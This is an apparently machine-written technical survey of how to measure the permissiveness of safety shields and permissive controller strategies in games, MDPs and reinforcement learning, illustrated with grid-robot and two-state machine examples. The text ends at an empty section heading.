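# Measuring the permissiveness of shields and controller strategies

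## What does it mean for a shield to leave an agent free?

A shield is a component that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. The agent is usually a program trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns from rewards by trial and error. Engineers compute the shield beforehand from a model of the agent's surroundings and a specification, an exact statement of what may and may not happen. Permissiveness is the amount of freedom the shield leaves the agent. The term also applies to controllers in general. A permissive controller offers a set of acceptable actions at each step, whereas an ordinary one prescribes a single action. Game theorists, control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers have all looked for controllers that restrict as little as possible, but they have measured permissiveness in different ways.

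### Models and strategies

One small example illustrates most of the definitions. A robot starts at the bottom left of a grid two cells high and three cells wide. The bottom-right cell is a pit, and the cell above it holds a charger. At each step the robot can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, but the floor is slippery, so a moving robot may slide one cell further in the same direction if there is one.

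A game graph treats the slide as a move by an opponent, the environment. Each position belongs to either the controller or the environment, and its owner picks the next move. Here the controller picks "east", and the environment then picks whether the robot travels one cell or two. A guarantee proved on a game graph holds whatever the environment does.

A Markov decision process (MDP) replaces the opponent with chance. It has a finite set S of states, an initial state, a finite set A of actions, and a function that gives the probability of every next state for each state and each action available there. In the MDP version of the grid, a robot that heads east from the start might slide into the pit with probability 0.1. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for each state and action. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how to turn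 an MDP into a game by deleting the probabilities and letting the environment choose among the outcomes. The game then treats a rare gust of wind the same as a common one.

A strategy, or policy in reinforcement learning, is a rule that chooses an action from the current state or from the history so far. "North from the start, then east until the charger" is a memoryless strategy for the robot because it depends only on the current cell. A multi-strategy gives a set of allowed actions instead, such as "north or stay" at the start. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) defines terms for relating the two. In the simplest, deterministic case, a multi-strategy θ assigns to each state s of the controller a non-empty set θ(s) of available actions. A strategy σ is compliant with θ if σ(s) lies in θ(s) for every such s. The multi-strategy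 is sound, or "winning" in the usual terminology of the literature on games, if every compliant strategy satisfies the specification.

For the specification "never enter the pit", whatever the floor does, this multi-strategy is sound:

| Cell | Available actions | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left (start) | north, east, stay | north, stay |
| Bottom middle | north, east, west, stay | north, west, stay |
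| Top left | east, south, stay | east, south, stay |
| Top middle | east, south, west, stay | east, south, west, stay |
| Top right (charger) | south, west, stay | west, stay |

The multi-strategy blocks three of the 17 available actions, and restoring any one of them would let the agent reach the pit. "North from the start, then east" complies with it, but "east from the start" does not, because of the slide.

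On a larger model, an algorithm finds such a table by working backwards. It starts with the unsafe states and adds every state from which the environment can force the play into the set, whatever the agent does. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region, and an action is safe if all its possible outcomes stay inside that region. The backward pass is needed because danger often begins well before the accident. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Its valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds, and an open valve lets in up to two litres a second. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since no water might flow out during those three seconds.

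### Shields before and after the choice

Shields began as add-ons for reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to learning agents and put them in two possible places. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses and hands it a list of safe actions. A post-posed shield waits for the agent's choice, passes it on if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe action. The current names are pre-shield and post-shield. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write them as functions:

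- pre-shield: S → 2^A, from a state to a set of actions
- post-shield: S × A → A, from a state and a proposed action to the action that the agent executes

At the start cell, the robot's pre-shield returns {north, stay}. A post-shield lets "north" through and turns "east" into, for example, "stay". (Usage varies. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, draw the line by time: for them a pre-shield works during training and a post-shield works on a finished policy.)

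The table above describes a function from states to sets of actions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, make the general point that when policies are deterministic, a memoryless pre-shield is essentially the same mathematical object as a multi-strategy. This is why results about permissive controllers, many of them older than shielding, are relevant to shields. The two objects differ when policies are randomised. A pre-shield may then specify which probability distributions over actions it accepts, such as those that choose east with probability at most one half, whereas the randomised multi-strategies of Dräger and colleagues randomly select a set of allowed actions and let the controller choose from it.

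A post-shield also specifies what replaces each choice it blocks. The choices it leaves unchanged define a pre-shield, but turning a pre-shield into a post-shield requires adding a replacement rule. Two different shields can therefore allow exactly the same policies, as Heck and colleagues note. Suppose the robot proposes "east" at every step. If the shield substitutes "stay" at the start cell, the robot never leaves it, but if the shield substitutes "north", the robot goes up and then east along the top row to the charger. A measure computed from the allowed sets alone gives both shields the same score.

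### Safe and useless

The pit stands for a safety objective, a requirement that something bad never happens. Every violation of such an objective shows up after finitely many steps. "Every request gets an answer within five time units" is also a safety objective, because a violation is visible as soon as the deadline passes. A liveness objective, such as "the robot reaches the charger", requires that something good eventually happens, or keeps happening. No finite record can show a violation of the charger objective, since the robot might still get there later.

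The multi-strategy in the table does not ensure liveness, because a robot can comply with it by staying in the start cell forever. A much stricter shield, which allows only "stay" in every cell, is also sound and would force the robot to do this.

Forbidding idleness is harder than forbidding the pit. The shield would have to push the agent towards the charger at some moment, when the agent might have gone there unprompted a little later. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to avoid this for agents that keep exploring. If the agent tries a random action every so often, the shield only has to keep it out of states from which it can no longer reach the goal, because its random actions will eventually take it there. The survey's example is a drone that must not drain its battery before it arrives. Without an assumption like this, the shield has to enforce particular actions.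 Anand and colleagues observe that liveness does not lend itself easily to permissive strategies, and give this as a reason why most shields so far have enforced only safety.

Control engineers had met the safe but useless controller decades earlier. In the theory of supervisory control, a system such as a factory line produces a sequence of events. An outside supervisor can disable some of them, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a history of the field, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall that a supervisor that disabled every event it could was often a formally correct but trivial solution. The founders of the theory therefore also required the controlled behaviour to be as rich as the specification permits, a requirement already present in a 1982 paper.

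Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, illustrate the demand for freedom with a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze. Each doorway lets only one of the animals through, and only in one direction. The supervisor can open or shut every door but one. It must ensure that the animals never share a room and that both can always return to their starting rooms, while giving them the greatest possible freedom of movement. In the solution, if the cat leaves its room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its own room and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the cat stays shut in, and the mouse can enter only the rooms from which it can return.

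The second requirement in the maze resembles liveness but is weaker, because it keeps the return possible without requiring anyone to return. Similarly, the robot's shield keeps the charger within reach, though the robot may never go there. The maze otherwise closely resembles shielding. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same demand for a learning agent when they require "minimum interference" from a shield, meaning that it forbids an action only if the action could endanger safety.

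### What the freedom is for

Permissiveness is also useful for reasons unrelated to learning. A fault may make an action that the controller relied on unavailable. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proposed comparing strategies by the sets of behaviours they allow. One reason it gave was that a controller with alternatives can do something else during a temporary fault instead of waiting for it to pass. In an example from Dräger and colleagues, a robot must reach a target in at most five moves on average, while a second robot sometimes gets in its way. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east first takes five. An ordinary controller would prescribe only south. Their multi-strategy allows both, so if the way south is closed, the robot can go east and still meet the requirement without any new computation.

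Requirements also change after the controller is finished. Bernet and colleagues consider a designer who refines a controller in stages. If an early version is too strict, it may exclude behaviour that a later stage needs. On the grid, the robot might later have to pick up a parcel in the bottom-middle cell before it charges. The strategy "north, then east" never visits that cell, but the multi-strategy in the table still allows a way down to it from the top row.

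Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a preemptive shield in effect gives a learning agent a different MDP, one without the blocked actions. If the best safe policy needs one of those actions, the agent cannot learn that policy. But more freedom does not always improve learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that shields often speed up learning by keeping the agent out of regions where it has nothing to gain, but that a restrictive shield can hinder the exploration needed to find a good policy.

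### Three quantities

These purposes call for different measurements. A designer who worries about broken actuators or later requirements wants to know what the shield allows in all the situations that might arise. This depends only on the shield and the model, not on any particular agent. One can measure it by comparing the sets of allowed behaviours, counting allowed actions (14 of 17 on the grid), or assigning a penalty to each blocked action, as Dräger and colleagues do.

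How often the shield stops a given agent is a different quantity, because it depends on the agent as well as the shield. On the grid, the shield never overrules a robot that goes north and then east. If a robot always chooses "east" from the start cell, a post-shield that substitutes "stay" overrules it at every step. Heck and colleagues found a similar gap on a simulated drone delivery task. A classical shield, which tolerates no risk, allowed 16% of the choices of an agent trained only for reward and 98.7% of those of an agent trained to be cautious.

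Lost reward, or value loss, is the best reward that any policy meeting the specification can earn, minus the best reward of any such policy that the shield allows. This loss depends on where the rewards are. Suppose the robot's shield also blocks "south" in the top-middle cell, which is a safe move. The count of allowed actions drops from 14 to 13. The value loss is zero if the only reward is at the charger, because the best route is still open. But if the only reward is in the bottom-middle cell, the robot can no longer earn anything, because that move was the last way in.

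## Is there always a single freest strategy?

Bernet and colleagues proposed comparing strategies by the behaviours they allow, which needs no numbers. The ideal shield would be a winning strategy that allows every behaviour any winning strategy allows. Such a strategy always exists for safety objectives but usually not for liveness objectives, for which researchers have proposed several substitutes.

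### Comparing plays

A play is the path through the game graph that the two players' moves produce. It may be finite or infinite. Game theorists often say "strategy" for multi-strategies too. For a strategy σ and a position v, let Beh(v, σ) be the set of plays that start at v and contain only controller moves that σ allows. If σ does not guarantee a win from v, this set is empty by definition, so allowing losing moves never makes a strategy more permissive. Then σ is at least as permissive as σ′ if

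Beh(v, σ′) ⊆ Beh(v, σ) for every position v.

On the grid with the pit, the shield that allows only "stay" is less permissive than the table of 14 allowed actions, because the table allows the robot to stay put forever and also allows other plays. But in many pairs of shields, neither is more permissive than the other. Suppose one designer removes "south" in the top-middle cell from the table and another removes "west" at the charger. Each of the resulting shields allows plays that the other forbids. Ranking such a pair requires a numerical measure, such as an average penalty for blocked moves.

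A strategy can therefore be "best" in this ordering in two senses. It is maximal if no winning strategy is strictly more permissive, and a game may have several maximal strategies. It is greatest if it is at least as permissive as every other winning strategy. The ordering identifies a freest shield only when a greatest strategy exists.

### Staying in the winning set

In a safety game, the algorithm that finds the winning region also yields the greatest strategy. It works backwards from the bad positions, and in each round it removes every controller position with no remaining successor and every environment position with a removed successor. The positions that remain form the winning region, or winning set, W. This set is a fixed point, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged, and it is the largest fixed point that contains no bad position. Every round but the last removes at least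 one position, so the procedure ends. On the grid, each cell is a controller position, and each pair of a cell and an action is an environment position. The first round removes the three pairs blocked in the table, and the second removes nothing.

The greatest strategy is memoryless and allows, in each controller position, exactly the moves that lead to another position in W. It is winning because the play never leaves W, whatever the environment does. It is also at least as permissive as any other winning strategy, because no winning strategy can allow a move out of W. From every position that the algorithm removed, the environment can force the play into a bad position.

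The greatest strategy is therefore the shield with minimum interference. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) examines how much a "position" has to include. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked, but not if it is moving fast. A limit on speed concerns the car's last two locations, and a limit on acceleration concerns the last three. The paper proves that if a safety rule concerns the last k + 1 states, the greatest strategy can work by remembering k states, and that in general fewer are not enough. It does not need to store the last state, because that is the one the next action leads to. The freest shield still exists for such rules, but its table covers histories instead of single states and can be far larger.

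### One more test

With a liveness objective, there may be no single freest strategy, even in a game with two states. For example, suppose a machine is either in testing or in production. It must go from testing to production, but from production it can either stay there or return to testing. The controller makes all the moves, and its task is to have the machine eventually settle in production.

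In a parity game, every position has a number, and the controller wins an infinite play if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. If testing is numbered 1 and production 2, the controller wins exactly when the machine returns to testing only finitely many times. Bernet and colleagues use this two-state game without the machine example. Parity games can express every ω-regular objective, including safety, liveness and combinations of the two.

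The controller can return to testing any finite number of times and still win, but it loses if it returns forever. Let σₖ be the strategy that allows at most k returns. Every σₖ is winning, and each is more permissive than the one before. Suppose some strategy τ is at least as permissive as all of them. However many returns have already taken place, τ must allow another, because some σₖ allows it. A controller that follows τ can therefore return forever, so τ is not winning. Hence no winning strategy is at least as permissive as all the others.

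The controller can win from both states, so the winning set is the whole game. A rule that only requires the controller to stay in that set therefore still allows endless testing.

Bernet and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every parity game that is not a safety game in disguise. The proof has five steps:

1. Let W be the set of positions from which the controller can win. If every infinite path inside W is winning, then the only danger is leaving W. The game is in effect a safety game, and "stay in W" is its greatest winning strategy.
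2. Otherwise, some infinite path P inside W is losing.
3. Take any winning strategy σ and any finite beginning u of P. Build a new strategy that allows the moves along u and switches to σ as soon as the play leaves u or reaches its end.
4. The new strategy is winning. The play is still in W at the switch, σ wins from there, and a finite beginning has no effect on which numbers keep recurring.
5. A greatest winning strategy would have to allow every finite beginning of P. But a strategy only ever rules on the next move after a finite history. If it allows every finite beginning of P, it allows P as well, and P is losing.

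A list of allowed moves can exclude an infinite play only by blocking it at a particular step. Under a safety objective, the list can block the move after which the agent can no longer guarantee safety. But under a liveness objective, blocking at any step is too early, because the agent could always have made progress one step later.

Adding a deadline gives the task a greatest strategy. "At most five returns to testing" is a safety objective once the position includes a count of returns, and σ₅ is its greatest strategy. But the original task had no such limit, and σ₆ fulfils it too. Bernet and colleagues cite the lack of a greatest strategy for such tasks as one reason supervisory control theory concentrates on safety.

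### A weaker goal for parity games

Whenever the controller can win a parity game, it can win without memory, which suggests a more modest standard. Bernet and colleagues call a strategy permissive if it allows every behavior that any memoryless winning strategy allows. They show that every parity game has a permissive strategy with finite memory.

Memory is sometimes necessary, as another of their examples shows. Suppose the machine also has a standby state, with the number 2. From production it can stay or go to standby, from standby it can go to production or testing, and from testing it must go to production. One maximal memoryless strategy blocks the move from standby to testing. Another blocks the move from production to standby, so a machine that starts in standby can still run one test. Allowing all the moves of both would let the machine cycle through production, standby and testing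 forever. A strategy with memory can include both by allowing the move from production to standby only before the first test.

The general construction uses a row of counters that works like an odometer. Each odd number p has its own counter, whose limit is the number of positions labelled p. The counter for the smallest odd number is the leading digit.

- When the play visits a position with an odd number p, counter p goes up by one, and the counters for larger odd numbers return to zero. If counter p is already at its limit, it returns to zero and the counter for the next smaller odd number goes up instead. If no smaller counter has room, the odometer overflows.
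- When the play visits a position with an even number, the counters for all larger odd numbers return to zero.

Pairing every position with every reading of the odometer gives a larger game, in which the controller only has to avoid an overflow. That is a safety objective, so the larger game has a greatest strategy. This strategy translates back into one for the original game, with the odometer as its memory.

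This strategy is winning. If the smallest recurring number in a play were an odd p, the play would eventually keep visiting p with no smaller number to reset its counter, and the odometer would overflow. The strategy also includes every memoryless winning strategy, because none of them can cause an overflow. To cause one, a play would have to visit some odd p more often than there are positions with that number, without meeting a smaller number in between. It would then pass through one of those positions twice. Since a memoryless strategy allows the same moves each time, the play could repeat that loop forever and lose.

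For the machine with a standby state, the counter has a limit of one because there is one testing position. The resulting strategy allows one test and then blocks the move from standby to testing. A designer could raise the limit to five to get a more permissive strategy, or to six for a still more permissive one. The construction uses the smallest limit that is guaranteed to include all memoryless strategies, but using those strategies as the benchmark is a convention. Bernet and colleagues note that one could equally ask for a strategy that includes all winning strategies with a memory of some fixed size.

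For a game with n positions and d different numbers, the algorithm takes time of order n^(d/2+1) and space of order n·d·log n. In 2002 these bounds matched the best known for the simpler task of deciding who wins. The larger game can be exponentially big, but the algorithm does not have to construct it. A lower odometer reading is never worse for the controller, so the algorithm only needs to store, for each position, the highest reading from which the controller can still win. The strategy allows a move if the updated reading does not exceed the value stored for the next position.

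Bernet and colleagues left open whether a smaller memory would do, but pointed out that one of polynomial size would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, which researchers had long sought. In *Succinct progress measures for solving parity games* (2017), Jurdziński and Lazić built much smaller counters. Their size is quasi-polynomial, with an exponent that grows with the logarithm of d instead of with d itself. Czerwiński, Daviaud and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound in *Universal trees grow inside separating automata* (2018). It applies to any safety automaton (a memory that can reject a play only by overflowing) that accepts all plays in which every loop favours the controller and rejects all losing plays. *Register Games* (2019) restates the condition in terms of plays that agree with a memoryless winning strategy, which are the plays a permissive strategy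 must include. A polynomial memory that works for all games of a given size therefore seems impossible, although a particular game may need very little memory.

*Down the Borel Hierarchy* (Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann, 2012) extends the idea to Muller games, in which the winner depends on exactly which positions the play visits infinitely often. The controller may need memory to win such a game, so memoryless strategies are no longer a useful benchmark. In one example, the controller moves from a middle position to either of two side positions. The environment can then keep the play there or send it back. If the environment keeps sending it back, the controller has to visit both sides infinitely often.

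Neider and colleagues assign a score to every set of positions that would make the opponent win. The score counts how many times the play has gone through the whole set since it last visited a position outside it. Earlier work had shown that a controller that can win at all can keep every score at two or below. "The opponent never scores three" is a safety objective, so it has a greatest strategy, which includes every strategy that keeps the scores below three. The safety game has at most (n!)³ positions if the Muller game has n. Here too, obtaining a greatest strategy requires adding a numerical limit that is not in the original objective.

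### Rules for edges instead of lists of moves

All these constructions keep the format of a multi-strategy, a list of allowed moves at each step. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, gave up that format. Their strategy templates impose rules on the edges of the game graph, and some of these rules concern the whole infinite play:

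| Rule | What a play has to do | Example on the robot's grid |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe edge | Never take it | "East" from the start, to avoid the pit |
| Co-live edge | Take it only finitely many times | "West" from the charger, if the robot must eventually remain there |
| Live group | If the play keeps returning to the start of an edge in the group, keep taking edges from the group | "East" from the top-middle cell, if the robot must visit the charger again and again |

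A strategy follows a template if all its plays obey the rules. The machine with two states needs only one rule, that the edge from production to testing is co-live. Every winning strategy follows it, including σ₁, σ₅ and σ₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, and it excludes endless testing. This does not contradict the proof above, because the template is not a list of allowed moves. No finite record of a play can show that the machine has returned to testing too often.

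Templates do not always include every winning strategy. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck prove that their safety templates do, but they give a counterexample for objectives of the form "visit this place again and again". Suppose a robot has to keep visiting a depot. From the hall it can walk to the depot or take a lift, which goes either to the depot or back to the hall. The algorithm produces a live group that contains only the walk, so a robot that keeps returning to the hall has to keep walking to the depot. A robot that tries the lift first, and walks only if the lift has brought it back, always gets to the depot. But if the lift takes it to the depot every time, the robot never walks, so the template excludes its strategy even though it wins.

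An older type of template, by Klein, Baier and Klüppelholz, captures all winning strategies. According to Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, it is more complicated than their own templates, takes more computation, and becomes very restrictive when a designer combines several objectives. In the worst case, computing their templates takes no longer than computing a single winning strategy with the corresponding standard algorithm. For a safety game, the time is proportional to the number of edges.

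The simple form also makes templates easy to combine. For a new objective, the algorithm computes a second template and merges the rules. Two templates can conflict, for example when one requires the agent to keep taking an edge that the other allows only finitely often. The algorithm then treats the position where they conflict as one to leave for good and computes the templates again. This can fail because a template may have excluded strategies that would meet both objectives. In one example, the first objective is to eventually stop visiting a position b, and the second is either to stay at another position a forever or to keep visiting b. Staying at a fulfils both, but the template for the second objective requires repeated moves towards b, so the algorithm finds a conflict and reports that the agent cannot win from any position.

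Such failures did not occur in the experiments. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck tested their tool on more than 1,400 games with several objectives, which they made by adding random objectives to games from a synthesis competition. The tool found the complete set of winning positions in every game it finished. When objectives were added one at a time, it took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for a standard solver that had to start again each time. When all objectives were given at the start, the template tool averaged 60 milliseconds and the standard solver 47, although the template tool was still faster in 93% of the games. In a separate test on more than 200 games, they declared random edges faulty, and most games had no conflict even when 30% of the edges failed. These results suggest that the templates keep enough freedom for later changes, but they do not measure how many winning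 strategies the templates exclude.

Others have since extended templates to more types of game. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) uses unsafe, co-live and live rules for games in which both players move at the same time.

### Deciding when to stop

A template leaves the timing open, but a running controller has to choose its next move, so it needs a rule for when to stop returning to testing. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck use the most cautious rule, which deletes all unsafe and co-live edges and alternates between the edges that remain. The controller wins, but it never uses a co-live edge, so the machine never goes back to testing.

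Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024), in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, wanted to keep some of that freedom. Their games include chance moves as well as an opponent, and the controller has to win with probability 1. Their procedure deletes only the unsafe edges. Every other edge starts with a weight of one, and the controller picks an edge at random in proportion to the weights. Two parameters then change the weights:

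- After each use of a co-live edge, the procedure multiplies its weight by α, which is less than one. With α close to one, the controller goes on using such edges for longer. With a small α, it soon turns to other edges.
- After each use of an edge in a live group, the procedure multiplies its weight by β, which is at least one. A larger β makes the controller head for its targets more often.

So a high α and a low β favour permissiveness over quick progress. Phalakarn and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy allows every play that the cautious procedure allows. If the strategy can use any co-live edge, it allows strictly more plays.

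They also argue that the controller has zero probability of using a co-live edge infinitely often, because each use makes the next one less likely. The two-state machine is a counterexample. Let α be one half. After k returns to testing, the edge to testing has weight 1/2ᵏ and the edge for staying in production has weight one, so the chance of another return is 1/(2ᵏ + 1) at every step. Because this chance is positive and stays fixed until the next return, that return eventually happens with probability 1. The machine therefore returns to testing infinitely often, at intervals that grow longer on average, and the controller loses.

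The weights would work if the co-live edge became less likely at every visit to production, whether or not the machine used it. They also work if staying in production belongs to a live group and β is greater than one, because the weight of staying then grows each time. In both cases the chances of another return shrink so fast that the returns stop with probability 1. Randomisation thus offers a partial way round the proof that no greatest strategy exists. Every finite number of returns can remain possible while an endless series has probability zero. (Shields that accept a real risk of failure need a different ordering.)

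### A shield with an adjustable push

In *Follow the STARs*, Anand and colleagues turn templates into a post-shield for policies that a reinforcement learner has already produced. STARs stands for "Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields". The shield needs to know which states can follow which, but not the transition probabilities or the rewards. It works on stochastic policies, which give each action a probability. At every step it takes the policy's probabilities and adjusts them according to the template and the history:

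- An unsafe action gets probability zero.
- A co-live action loses γ for every time the agent has already taken it.
- An action in a live group gains γ for every visit to the group's states since the agent last took an action from the group.

The shield replaces negative values with zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. It then removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ and rescales again. The enforcement parameter γ controls how strongly the shield intervenes, and an operator can change it while the agent is running. For example, an operator might set a high γ when a robot's battery is nearly empty and a low one after it has charged.

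Suppose a policy for the two-state machine chooses testing half of the time in production, with γ at 0.1 and θ at 0.05. After three returns to testing, the adjusted values are 0.2 for testing and 0.5 for staying, so the chance of another return is 29%. After five returns, the value for testing is zero and the machine stays in production for good. With γ at 0.01, the shield would allow nearly fifty returns. There is again a definite limit on returns, without which a controller could not be guaranteed to stop, but the limit now depends on γ, θ and the policy's original probabilities.

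A live group has the opposite effect, raising the probability of a move that the robot neglects. Suppose the robot on the grid has to keep visiting the charger, but in the top-middle cell its policy gives east a probability of only 10% and each of the three other actions 30%. With the same settings, ten visits without a move east raise the probability of that move to 55%. After fifty such visits, the probability of each other action has fallen to 5%, so the shield removes those actions and the robot has to go east.

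The shielded policy always follows the template, so it fulfils the objective from every state where that is possible. This guarantee holds in all cases if the designer treats chance as an opponent when computing the template, and with probability 1 otherwise.

Anand and colleagues also prove limits on the interference. For any history length and any tolerance ε, γ and θ can be set small enough that the probability of each history of that length that could still lead to success falls by at most ε. A second result bounds the average change to the policy's action probabilities over an infinite run, but only for templates without unsafe or co-live actions. This restriction makes sense because a shield that must permanently stop an action cannot keep its long-run interference close to zero if the policy keeps choosing that action.

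Similar limits hold for the reward. If the objective is achievable from every state, small settings keep the discounted reward, which gives later rewards less weight, within ε of its value without the shield. For the average reward over an infinite run, the result also requires that every state can be reached from every other, so the agent can return to the rewards after each detour. But under that condition, a policy that gives every action some probability already visits each state infinitely often without a shield. The shield makes these visits more frequent and can turn rare, accidental ones into regular ones.

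To measure this frequency, Anand and colleagues generated 383 random grids with walls, between 5 and 13 cells on each side. Each grid had a region with rewards and a region that the robot had to keep visiting. The two regions were far apart in 189 grids and close together in 194. The robot's policy maximised the average reward and ignored the region it had to visit. Each run lasted 100,000 steps.

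For comparison, Anand and colleagues also perturbed the policy at random, which makes the robot wander until it happens to enter the required region. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often. Random changes could not raise the frequency above a very low level, whereas a higher γ could make the visits very frequent. These more frequent visits lowered the reward, and it fell faster when the two regions were far apart because each visit took more steps.

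The random perturbation is a weak baseline. Anand and colleagues did not compare their shield with the two most similar ones because the tools were not accessible. They also applied their shield to a simulated lunar lander whose policy landed safely but not always on the pad. A safety shield can prevent a crash but cannot guide the lander to the pad, whereas the template shield steers it towards the pad.

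## How do penalties put a number on blocked moves?

Comparing strategies by the plays they allow leaves many pairs unranked, and for most liveness objectives it produces no single best strategy. A numerical score can rank any two strategies. *Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games* (Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues, 2009) proposed a score that adds a penalty for each move a multi-strategy blocks. The most permissive winning multi-strategy is the one with the lowest penalties. The result depends on how the penalties add up over a play, and a lower score does not always mean more freedom.

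### The worst play sets the penalty

Bouyer and colleagues start with reachability objectives, in which the controller has to bring the play to a goal whatever the environment does. Every edge of the game graph has a weight, a whole number that may be zero. At each controller position, the multi-strategy pays the weights of all the edges it blocks there. The payments add up along the play, so a position that the play visits twice costs twice. The penalty of a multi-strategy σ is its worst case:

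penalty(σ, v) = the largest total weight that σ blocks along any play it allows from v

If every weight is one, the total is the number of blocked moves. A designer can give a higher weight to a move that may matter later, such as the robot's only way down to a cell where it might have to pick up a parcel.

The main example in the 2009 paper has four positions, a goal and a losing position:

| Position | Moves that matter for the penalty (weight in brackets) |
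|---|---|
| a | to b (5), to c (1), to d |
| b | to the goal, to the losing position (6) |
| c | back to a |
| d | to the goal, to b (2) |

At b the controller has to block the move to the losing position, for a penalty of 6. At d it can block the move to b, for a penalty of 2, and go straight to the goal. If it leaves that move open, the worst play goes through b and incurs the penalty of 6. The least penalty from d is therefore 2.

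At a, the controller does better to block only the move to c than to block the moves to both b and c. Blocking only the move to c adds a penalty of 1, and the worst play then goes through b and adds another 6, for a total of 7. Blocking both moves sends every play to d, where the later penalty is only 2, but the total is 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. The extra block adds 5 at a and reduces the later penalty by only 4.

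Leaving the move to c open as well would add no penalty at a, but the play could then cycle between a and c forever without reaching the goal. The controller can allow the move to c any fixed number of times and then block it. The penalty is still 7, because a visit to a adds no penalty while all three moves are open.

Penalties apply to the edges that a controller blocks, whereas ordinary travel costs apply to the edges that the play takes. If the weights in this game were travel costs, the best strategy from a would go through b, at a total cost of 6. A controller that minimises travel costs gains nothing from a multi-strategy, because an extra option can only make the worst play worse. Under penalties, an extra option can still make the worst play worse, but allowing it avoids the penalty for blocking it.

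Bouyer and colleagues nevertheless show that each kind of game translates into the other. To turn penalties into costs, they treat each set of allowed moves as a single move, whose cost is the total weight of the moves it blocks. The environment then picks one move from the set. A position with 20 moves has over a million such sets, so the new game can be exponentially larger. The opposite translation is small. It adds a halfway position to every edge, with an exit to the losing position whose weight equals the edge's travel cost. A controller that takes the edge has to block the exit, so it incurs the same amount as a penalty.

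### Sorting the successors

The large translation suggests that finding the least penalty takes exponential time. The 2009 paper gives a polynomial algorithm that avoids the translation. It computes, for every position v, the least penalty P_j(v) with which the controller can win within j moves. At the start, P_0 is zero at the goal and infinite everywhere else. At an environment position, P_{j+1} is the largest value of P_j among the successors. At a controller position with successors u_1, …, u_p, the controller chooses a non-empty set I of successors to allow:

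P_{j+1}(v) = min over I of [ Σ_{s ∉ I} weight(v, u_s) + max_{s ∈ I} P_j(u_s) ]

The sum is the charge for the blocked moves, and the maximum is the worst penalty still to come.

There are 2^p − 1 possible sets, but the algorithm has to examine only p of them. It sorts the successors by P_j, from lowest to highest. Suppose a set allows some successor but blocks an earlier one. Allowing the earlier one too removes its weight from the penalty and cannot raise the maximum, because the set already contains a successor whose P_j is at least as high. The enlarged set is therefore at least as good. Repeating this step fills every gap, so one of the best sets consists of the first k successors in the sorted list, for some k from 1 to p.

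In the example, the first round gives b the value 6 and d the value 2. In the second round, the order at position a is d, b, c, and there are three prefixes:

| Allowed from a | Charge at a | Worst penalty to come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| d, b | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| d, b, c | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Position c has an infinite value because the controller cannot yet win from there in the moves available. One round later its value is 7, since the controller can win by going back to a. After another round, allowing all three successors also gives a total of 7. This corresponds to the multi-strategy that leaves c open for a limited time.

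The number of rounds never has to exceed the number of positions. The translation into costs implies that some memoryless multi-strategy is optimal. A winning memoryless multi-strategy cannot let the play visit a position twice, because the play could then repeat the loop forever.

The multi-strategy produced by the recursion may need memory, since it depends on how many moves are left. Bouyer and colleagues remove the memory in a second step. When several histories lead to the same position, they compare the multi-strategy's continuations after each history. They keep the one with the lowest remaining penalty, or the shortest if there is a tie, and use it at every visit. They start with the position whose best continuation has the lowest remaining penalty and work through the others in turn. No replacement raises the penalty, so the resulting memoryless multi-strategy is winning and optimal.

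### A low penalty with few plays

The strategy with the lowest penalty can allow very little. Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors, and every move has weight 1. The left door leads straight to the goal. The right door leads to a row of ten rooms, each with two harmless passages onwards and one trapdoor. If the controller leaves both doors open, it has to block all ten trapdoors, and its penalty is 10. Blocking the right door instead reduces the penalty to 1, but leaves the robot only the left-hand route.

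The first multi-strategy allows 1,025 plays, one through the left door and 2¹⁰ through the right. The second allows only one play. The first is strictly more permissive under Bernet and colleagues' ordering, but its penalty is ten times as high. A shield with minimum interference would also leave the right door open, because the robot can pass through it safely.

Bouyer and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not comparable to the earlier ones, because cutting off a branch early may avoid a large penalty later. A designer could keep the right door open by giving it a weight above ten. But to choose that weight, the designer would have to know how many moves are blocked behind the door. A fair weight would also have to reflect how much freedom lies behind it, which the penalty does not measure.

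The penalty also depends only on the worst play, so two multi-strategies can have the same penalty from the starting position even if one allows all the plays of the other and more. In the game with positions a, b, c and d, a controller that starts at a could leave the move from d to b open. The play from a through d and b then has a penalty of 1 + 0 + 6 = 7, the same as the existing worst play from a to b. The algorithm blocks the move anyway, because it searches for a multi-strategy that is optimal from every position, including d.

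### Charging less for later blocks

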